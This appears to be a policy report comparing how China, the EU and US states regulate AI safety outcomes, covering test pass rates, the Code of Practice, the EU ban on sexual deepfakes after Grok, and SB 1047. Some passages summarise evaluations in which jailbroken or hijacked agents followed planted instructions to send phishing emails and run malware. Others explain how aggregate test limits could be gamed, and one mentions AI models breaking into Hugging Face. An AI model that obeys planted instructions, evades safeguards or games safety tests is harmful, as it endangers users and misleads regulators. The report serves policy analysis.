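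Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures don't define the quoted phrase. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes the same trigger and duties in earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022.

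The route to market has four main steps.

1. The developer writes banks of test questions and tests the model, or hires an outside assessor to do so.
2. It records a result for each provision of the standard. If it did the work in-house, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment sign the report.
3. It submits the report with its filing, through the local branch of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.
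4. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing.

A company whose app merely calls a model that someone else has filed can use a simpler local registration.

The Measures describe this as a filing, not a licence, and set no score that guarantees acceptance. But the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Completing the filing therefore works much like permission to launch. Article 20 provides for "technical measures" against services offered from abroad that break the rules, and these presumably include blocking.

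By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 in January and February, and a later Digital Policy Alert notice adds 72 in March and April, for a total of 868. These lists leave out services that tried and failed, so they can't show how hard the test is.

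### The questions and the limits

The test comes from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also called TC260-003, sets out how to carry out the assessment that Article 17 requires. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on 1 November 2025 and kept the same main limits. Some of the companies that take the test helped to write the new standard, which was published by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and lists Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek among its drafters.

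Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of prohibited content, such as inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and obscenity
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medical information

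An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31. The developer also tests whether the model refuses the right questions.

| What the developer tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

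The developer has to reach the 90 per cent pass rate twice, once when people mark the answers and once when software marks them using keywords and classifiers. The developer should update all the question banks at least once a month.

A developer also may not use a training data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy" information. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the training data, at least 96 per cent should be acceptable, so a sample of 4,000 may contain up to 160 unacceptable ones.

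### A model takes the test

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 questions from its main bank. Its staff find forbidden content in 80 of the model's answers, and its software finds such content in 95 answers to a second sample. The model passes both checks because each allows up to 100 such answers.

The developer then draws 300 questions that the model should refuse. The model answers 12 and passes, because the limit is 15. It also refuses 15 of the 300 questions that it should answer, which is exactly the 5 per cent limit and still a pass. Under the 2025 standard's assessment method, one more refusal would make the whole result for output safety "non-compliant".

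Developers can meet these limits partly because they know the types of question in advance and write the questions themselves. The 2025 standard even suggests that they build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model and test again. The model has to refuse only questions that are "obviously" extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, and it may fail a fixed share of the time.

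The limit on refusals stops developers from gaming the test in the easiest way, by having the model refuse everything. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't just block every question about Chinese politics. It has to train the model to tell acceptable political questions from unacceptable ones, which is harder.

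But the limits apply to all the risks together, so a model can fail completely on one risk and still pass. The bank of questions a model should refuse must include at least 20 for each of 17 risks. If a bank of 500 contained exactly 20 questions on promoting terrorism, a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all the terrorism questions and refused everything else would usually pass. A regulator could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each risk.

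### What is binding

The duty to assess and file is law. The status of the numbers is less clear.

TC260 used "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. In the 2024 document, the limits of 90, 95 and 5 per cent were requirements, while the sizes of the question banks were recommendations. A developer could report that it did not conform to a provision if it explained why. It could show that another method achieved the same effect, or describe how it planned to meet the requirement later. The overall conclusion would then be that the model partially met the requirements, and the document doesn't specify whether the regulator should accept such a filing.

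The 2025 standard keeps only the 90 per cent limit in its main text. It moves the limits on refusals, along with the sizes of the question banks and samples, to an appendix marked "for reference". The main text still requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but sets no numerical limit for either. The whole standard is also only recommended, as the "T" in "GB/T" indicates.

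A developer would be unwise to treat the numbers as optional, because the standard's introduction says that it supports filing, testing and evaluation. An official judging a report will probably start from the figures in the appendix. It is harder to know how strictly officials apply them. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, says it is unclear how far companies will follow such standards while they rush to release new models. It also says that the standards body has become less transparent.

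The authorities do enforce the wider rules. In July 2026 the internet regulator reported that it had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI. The figures come from *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, and its summary doesn't break the products down by type of violation. In the same month, separate rules for chatbots that imitate people came into force, and the regulator announced that seven services that run AI models on a phone had completed their filings. The state planning agency also said it would speed up work on a general AI law, which could give the test a firmer legal basis.

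### What the test measures

The first two groups, prohibited content and discrimination, contain 17 of the 31 risks. The main bank must include at least 50 questions for each of these 17 and at least 20 for each of the other 14. That makes a minimum of 850 questions on the first two groups and 280 on the remaining three, and the developer can distribute the other 870 as it likes. The bank of questions that the model should refuse needs to cover only the first two groups. CSET interprets the standards as reflecting the leadership's concern that AI tools might produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

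The two documents give little attention to weapons and hacking. The 2024 document told developers to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, and to be cautious about systems that might deceive people or copy themselves. It set no test for any of this, and the requirements in the 2025 standard omit the instruction. A developer could write questions about nerve agents under "other content prohibited by laws", but neither document requires questions about weapons or hacking, so a model could reach 90 per cent without being asked how to attack a power station.

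Both documents address hostile users, but mostly through required procedures, and neither limits how many attacks may succeed. Developers must monitor what users type to prevent injection and other attacks. An assessor checks for a monitoring system, a method of detecting attacks, and logs.

Developers must also act against users who repeatedly enter prohibited content. In 2024, TC260 told them to take measures such as suspending the service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, each developer sets its own limit and announces it to users. The Interim Measures also require a provider that discovers illegal use to act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. This may deter a customer whose identity the provider knows, but it depends on the provider noticing the misuse.

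### Chinese models under attack

The best-known test of Chinese safeguards under attack is a US government evaluation, published by CAISI in September 2025, of three models from DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on US frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

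CAISI is an agency of a rival state. It did the evaluation because a presidential plan told it to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI chose the models and the jailbreaks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, it ran copies of the weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so it would have missed any filters around the model. Missing those filters matters less for a comparison with the Chinese test, because the 90 per cent limit also applies to the model's direct output, before any later processing.

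An independent result answers much of this criticism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official interface. It found that the model refused every direct harmful request, but that its safeguards failed almost completely under attack. The requests concerned weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism and did not come from a Chinese question bank. Even so, the result shows that a model can refuse every direct request and still offer almost no protection against someone who tries to get around its safeguards.

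CAISI's later findings are less one-sided, which makes it harder to dismiss the agency as a propagandist. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious cyber requests that CAISI wrote, both when CAISI made them plainly and when it used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. No publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against the model, and it withstood CAISI's own automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as closed US models.

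The same model never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks to develop working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI again ran downloaded weights and acknowledges that the developer's own service might have given different results, especially on safeguards.

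A second government joined the testing in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The two institutes had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results can't be used to compare those safeguards with Kimi K3's.

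The effects of political training are clearer, at least in Chinese. CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. The Chinese standard requires question banks in every language a service supports, so a developer that followed it would test the English answers too.

Regulators could extend the Chinese test to cover attacks without changing its form. Developers would repeat the questions that the model should refuse, this time combined with known jailbreaks, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and the answers would have to meet a separate limit. Such a test might have exposed the weakness in DeepSeek V4 Pro before release. It would still miss jailbreaks invented later, and people who download the weights could remove the refusals altogether.

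## The European Union: risk duties for general models and a ban on sexual imagery

Unlike China's rules, the European Union's AI Act sets no pass rates. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, and largely lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban comes much closer to requiring a safety outcome, but the maker of a general image generator breaches it only if the generator's safeguards are inadequate.

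### From Article 55 to a decision on release

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate and red-team the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Most of these are duties to follow a process. The duty to mitigate concerns a result, but Article 55 does not specify how low the risk has to be.

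*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way for developers to comply with their legal duties. The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has met those duties. Meta declined to sign. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. CSET considered that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

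A developer that follows the chapter works through these steps before release.

1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. The developer also looks for others, for example by studying incidents with similar models.
2. It sets acceptance criteria. For each compulsory risk, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to keep the risk acceptable.
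3. It adds a safety margin, to allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, later improvements to the model, and users who get around the safeguards.
4. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or just a word such as "moderate".
5. It adds safeguards, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Jailbreaking is one of the Code's two examples of such pressure, and fine-tuning the model is the other.
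6. It goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it withholds, restricts or recalls the model as necessary, improves the safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Suppose a developer has a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software. The developer decides that the risk is acceptable if expert red-teamers fail to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, and doubles this to 2,000 hours as a safety margin. The red-teamers find one after 1,400 hours. The developer has to hold the model back, repair the safeguards and test again, even though the safeguards held for more than 1,000 hours.

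The rule against going ahead with an unacceptable risk is an outcome duty that covers development and use as well as release. But the developer proposes the threshold and judges whether the model meets it. A competitor could choose a threshold of 200 hours for the same kind of model and release it after an easier test.

The developer's freedom has limits. Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to adopt at least the state of the art in most cases, so 200 hours would be hard to justify if everyone else used 1,000. The developer must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release. The report includes a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

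After release, the developer gives independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. This access includes the version with the fewest safeguards, which outsiders rarely see. The developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These provisions let outsiders check more of what the developer knows about its model, though the developer still selects the evaluators under its own published criteria.

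A single jailbreak would not automatically breach the Code. Amazon's narrow bypass would not have affected Anthropic's justification for Fable 5 if that justification was that nobody knew of a universal jailbreak, but it would have undermined a justification that relied on the model refusing to write any exploit, and Anthropic would have had to reassess the risk. Developers must write down beforehand the conditions their justification depends on, which makes it harder to reinterpret the safety case after something goes wrong.

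### What the Commission can do about a bad judgement

A developer can misjudge how much risk is acceptable, or set a low standard because it wants to release the model. It doesn't need the Commission's approval for its safety framework or its report on the model, so the EU has no equivalent of the veto in Gottheimer's American bill. The Commission's main powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties.

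The Commission can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, with access that may extend to source code. It can then request that the developer comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Fines for these developers go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

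The Commission started with the mildest of these powers, sending requests for information in late August 2026. Such requests matter more under this system than under a fixed limit, because an inspector first needs to know which threshold the developer chose and why. If the law set a numerical pass rate, the inspector could rerun the test and compare the score with that rate.

An EU evaluation would rarely be as quick as Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, and that slowness is a disadvantage in an emergency. But the Commission can make a developer's promises legally binding, whereas Anthropic's promises to the US government were not. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel or change a fine.

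Article 55 of the Act requires mitigation but does not specify how much, and the Code calls for the developer to set a figure. This would make the first serious dispute hard to resolve. If the Commission thought 1,000 hours of red-teaming was too little, it would have to explain why a different figure was right, even though it has less experience of the model than the company.

### Grok's image editing

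The Code's four compulsory risks do not include sexual imagery, so xAI could have followed every step for them and still released an image editor that undressed people. In late December 2025, xAI added picture editing to Grok, which is built into the social network X. Users began asking Grok to remove or replace the clothes of women and girls in photographs. iKNOW Politics describes an avalanche of sexualised fakes, which users created and shared directly on X.

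The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. That is about 190 a minute. "Sexualised" is broader than "nude", so the figure includes images that the later EU ban would not cover.

India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok until X gave them assurances about its safeguards. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok and opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Data-protection authorities investigated under EU privacy law. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act.

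X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but did not remove the feature. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said it would block such images where they were illegal.

The new limits did not work reliably. Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other, and Grok still returned sexualised versions in response to most of their prompts, in some cases after they had told it that the person pictured did not consent. The tests were small and lasted only a few days, but they needed no specialist jailbreak, and X had promised to stop this kind of request.

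In February, 61 privacy authorities worldwide also issued a joint statement reminding companies that their image generators must comply with the law, Biometric Update reports. In Britain, Ofcom could investigate X as a platform where people share images, but it said the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate how the separate Grok service created them.

### How the ban entered the AI Act

The EU was already amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant mostly to simplify the law and delay some duties. In comments published by the Council of the European Union, Finland objected to adding a new prohibition, arguing that it would slow the package and make the law less predictable for companies. Ireland supported the addition. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* that the member states included a ban on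 sexual deepfakes in their joint position in March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the whole package.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, accepts that the harms are real but calls the bans rushed. Legislators did not use the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. A slower review might have settled some of the definitions that the Commission is now trying to explain in guidelines.

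The wording changed during the negotiations. Parliament's version exempted companies with "effective safety measures", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. That would have invited the objection that a filter was not effective if someone had just bypassed it. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* describes the exemption as a way to spare general-purpose models that already had protections. The final text uses "reasonable and adequate", which takes into account the developer's effort and circumstances.

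### Does it forbid the result or poor safeguards?

The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, contains two rules for companies that put a system on the market. If prohibited images are the system's intended purpose, the ban applies whatever safeguards it has. For any other system, the ban applies only if both of these conditions hold:

- the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification
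- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" the images, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

To prove that a general image generator is illegal, an inspector who finds one prohibited image therefore also has to show that others could get similar results and that the safeguards are too weak.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the explanations that accompany the law's articles. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the law. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited images. A company with the best available filter could still fail if that filter let too many such images through. "Demonstrably" also suggests that the company needs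 evidence, such as test results, and that effort alone is not enough.

This makes the rule stricter than a duty to take reasonable care but less strict than a requirement of zero failures. Here is how it would probably apply to some typical cases.

| Case | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A website that advertises undressing people in photographs and never checks for consent | Yes, because prohibited images are its purpose |
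| A general image editor that undresses real people whenever a user rewords the request | Very probably, because the result is reproducible and a reworded request is foreseeable |
| A well-guarded editor that fails once, in a way nobody can repeat | Probably not |
| An open-weight model that makes such images only after extensive retraining | Probably not, if the retraining counts as a significant modification |
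| A realistic fake of a politician in a bikini | Generally not, because the ban requires exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity |
| An advertising agency that deliberately gets a prohibited image out of a lawful system | Yes, but the agency is in breach and not necessarily the developer |

Fake pictures of people in bikinis caused much of the anger about Grok. One showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico. The recitals exclude from the ban realistic, partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. A company could therefore comply and still let users make many of the images that led to the ban, although other laws on privacy and harassment may apply.

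Euronews (2026) reports that the ban also affects users caught making these images, but it applies only to those who count as "deployers" under the Act, a term that excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI to make a nude image of a classmate is thus mainly a matter for national criminal law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Euronews, "we cannot enforce human behaviour here", and described the ban as aimed at the technology.

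Britain relied more on criminal law. Early in 2026 it brought into force an offence of creating or requesting intimate images of adults without their consent, and the government announced a separate ban on supplying tools designed to make them. The ban would cover a website built to undress people in photos, but it would be harder to apply to something like Grok, which has many other uses and is the kind of system the second EU rule covers.

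### Why this harm suits an outcome rule

The harm in a request about software flaws depends on who is asking, but most of the harm in sexual imagery is visible in the output. A classifier can estimate whether a finished picture shows a realistic person with exposed intimate parts, without predicting what the user will do next.

Image developers can also meet the rule even when they cannot judge consent, by using a filter that refuses every realistic nude. The product would lose only some uses in art, medicine and adult entertainment.

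Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case, because consent is irrelevant and the ban applies whether or not the child is real or identifiable. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting such material, explains that AI can produce it without starting from an existing photograph. A rule about what the system generates covers those images, which a rule about copying known images would miss.

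The EU did not set a maximum failure rate. A filter that blocked 99 per cent of Grok's estimated 3 million images would still have let through about 30,000 in eleven days, and most people would not call that reliable prevention. If regulators want "reliably" to mean the same thing for every developer, they will eventually need a standard set of test requests and a limit on failures, with a separate limit for material involving children.

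### Photographs, consent and existing images

The law permits some products designed to make nude images, provided that the people depicted have explicitly consented, so the developers of these products cannot simply block all nudity. According to the recitals, these products should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A checkbox would be unlikely to qualify, because an abuser could tick it without the depicted person's consent. Checking the user's face against the uploaded photograph would provide stronger evidence but would require collecting more sensitive data.

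A developer also has trouble knowing whether a face belongs to an identifiable person. It can recognise celebrities, but most victims are not famous, and a system that could recognise everyone would create a serious privacy problem. A more practical approach is to treat any face in an uploaded photograph as real and refuse to undress the person.

When a system edits a picture rather than making one from a written description, the developer has both the original and the result, so software can compare them. Applying the ban on intimate images requires the same comparison, because a change counts as manipulation only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or alters the sexual activity shown. Brightening an existing nude photograph or changing its background is outside the ban.

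Because of this exception, makers of ordinary photo software do not have to investigate every nude picture it sharpens. The exception also allows someone to use AI to improve an intimate photograph that an ex-partner never agreed to share, an abuse the AI Act leaves to other laws.

### Models that users can change

The words "without requiring significant technical modification" matter most for open-weight models. Some open image generators come with a separate filter that a user can switch off by changing a line of code. If that change doesn't count as significant, the developer cannot rely on the filter and would have to make the model itself bad at producing such images, for instance by removing nude pictures from the training data. If it does count, the developer could comply by including a filter that anyone with a little technical knowledge can remove in minutes.

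AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned during the negotiations that the ban could go too far with open-source AI. It argued that providers should not be liable for other people's misuse or jailbreaks if they take proper precautions and do not explicitly make such images easier to create. The final law partly reflects this argument, since its recitals allow regulators to take into account how a model is distributed when they judge how its developer should correct misuse.

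The law still requires developers to plan for foreseeable jailbreaks. After Grok, they can easily foresee that users will reword a request or start from a slightly altered photograph. A developer has a better excuse if somebody retrains the model on thousands of sexual images. Small add-on files that give an image model a new ability in seconds fall between those cases. One person does the retraining and many others download the file, so regulators will have to decide whose effort counts as the modification.

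### The legality of testing

Researchers can test whether an image editor will undress adults by using photographs of consenting people, as the Reuters reporters did. They cannot test for child sexual abuse material in the same way, because making or possessing it is a serious crime. A developer that red-teams its model thoroughly, as is usually advised, could therefore commit that crime while trying to show that it complies with another law.

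The EU's ban on this material makes an exception where national law recognises a defence for legitimate work. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the example of red-teaming to check compliance. But a recital cannot create a defence in a country's criminal code. A company with testers in two member states might therefore need different procedures in each, and an independent researcher without a legal department might sensibly decide not to test.

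The British government proposed a more direct answer in November 2025, announcing legislation to let authorised developers and child-protection organisations test models for this ability. Authorisation limits who handles the material and gives testers legal certainty, but it also lets the authorities choose who may check a company's claims.

Testers can do part of their work without making illegal images. They can send prohibited requests to the filter with image generation switched off, or check whether the training data contained both children and sexual content. These checks show whether a particular safeguard works, but they are weaker evidence of what the complete system would produce, which determines whether it complies with the ban.

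### The first day of enforcement

Breaches of the ban carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum percentage for the duties on general-purpose models. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before the guidelines were final.

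Enforcement is split between EU and national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems built by the same corporate group as the underlying model, with some exceptions, and the Commission handles those embedded in the largest online platforms. Grok on X would therefore be handled at EU level. Many undressing websites run on models made by someone else, so national authorities supervise them.

Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue mapped 181 of these websites, which together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the news site 444. Nine of the ten most popular in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, UA.News reports, citing the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The operators of these websites can hardly claim to have reasonable safeguards, because undressing people is what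 their products are for. The difficulty is finding them and making them comply.

On 2 December the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. But fifteen months after the AI Act's deadline for appointing national regulators, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had none, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

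## US state laws: from "unreasonable risk" to published safety plans

Two US state legislatures have voted to bar developers from releasing a frontier model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but neither ban became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. New York's legislators agreed to remove the ban from their bill, the RAISE Act, so that Governor Kathy Hochul would sign it, which she did in December 2025. Both states instead require developers to publish safety plans and follow them, much as the EU's Code of Practice does, but with less supervision.

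### What SB 1047 would have prohibited

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "critical harm" meant one of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
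- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime for a person
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Under the bill's uplift test, harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Other models covered by the bill did not count as "elsewhere", so a developer could not have excused its model for providing information by pointing out that a rival's covered model provided it too.

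Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards.

Those are duties of process or care. Section 22603(c) came closer to a duty of result. It prohibited release "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Read literally, it could require a company that had taken every reasonable precaution to withhold its model because the remaining risk was too great. The same prohibition applied to the company's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance.

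The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy of the model under its control. An engineer can test this directly by checking whether those copies stop running. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Two members of Congress revived the idea after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*.

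California's attorney general could have sued over any breach of SB 1047 and asked a court to stop it. If the breach caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30 per cent for later breaches. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

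### How a court would judge an unreasonable risk

The bill did not define "unreasonable", but the word has a long history in negligence law. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. A person is negligent who leaves out a precaution with a burden *B* when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss it would cause. Courts rarely do the sum, but they weigh the same things.

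Suppose a developer's model, with its current safeguards, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. The expected loss is $2 million a year. The developer is considering a better classifier, with identity checks as a further step. The costs below include the cost of turning away harmless customers.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Chance of the attack afterwards | Expected loss avoided per year |
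|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | $1 million | 1 in 4,000 | $1.5 million |
| Identity checks as well | $3 million | 1 in 20,000 | $0.4 million more |

The classifier costs less than the loss it prevents, so leaving it out would be negligent. The identity checks cost more than they save, so the developer may do without them. But if the real chance of an attack were ten times as high, the checks would save $4 million and the developer would need them. If it were a tenth as high, the classifier would save only $150,000, and the developer could reasonably skip both. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack to within a factor of ten, so two honest experts could easily give a court opposite answers.

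Common practice helps to fill the gap. One of SB 1047's four considerations for judging reasonable care was whether the developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of similarly powerful models. A developer without the better classifier would have had a poor defence if every rival ran it, and a stronger but still not safe one if none did. Hand had already held, in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, that a whole industry can lag behind in adopting a device it ought to use.

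Under the bar on release, a court would also have weighed the remaining expected loss against the model's benefits. With the classifier in place, that loss is $500,000 a year, and a widely used model would pass easily. The comparison gets much harder if the remaining risk is a tiny chance of an epidemic, because many people would refuse to accept that risk in exchange for better software, however good the software was.

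### The argument that ended in a veto

Supporters of SB 1047 wanted to prevent harms that lawsuits could not remedy. A company that enables an epidemic cannot pay for the damage, and because bankruptcy limits what it can lose, it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, also pointed out that the largest developers had already promised to test for these dangers, which the bill would have required them to do.

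OpenAI, Meta and other companies opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set rules on national security and that the bill would drive development out of California. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Developers of open-weight models complained more specifically that they would have to answer for what strangers did with their work. The bill did extend the developer's duties to many modified copies, but it counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it did not cover the cheap retraining that removes a model's refusals. A court might have covered those cases anyway by finding that the original release had enabled the harm.

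Newsom gave two main reasons in his veto message. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could create a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) simply attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

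The first reason has held up fairly well, since the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. The second is weaker for the harms the bill covered. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous wherever its developer sells it, even if some customers only use it to draft emails.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended principles based on "trust but verify". Wiener then wrote a second, much narrower bill, SB 53, to put the report's recommendations into law.

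### New York removes its ban

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban much like California's. Under that version, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if its deployment would pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. According to the National Law Review, critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

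The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the ban gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. A court would have made the final decision, but a developer planning a release would have had to guess which risks the attorney general considered unreasonable, and the arithmetic above suggests that these guesses could vary widely. Transformer reported in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that one industry group spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in the state.

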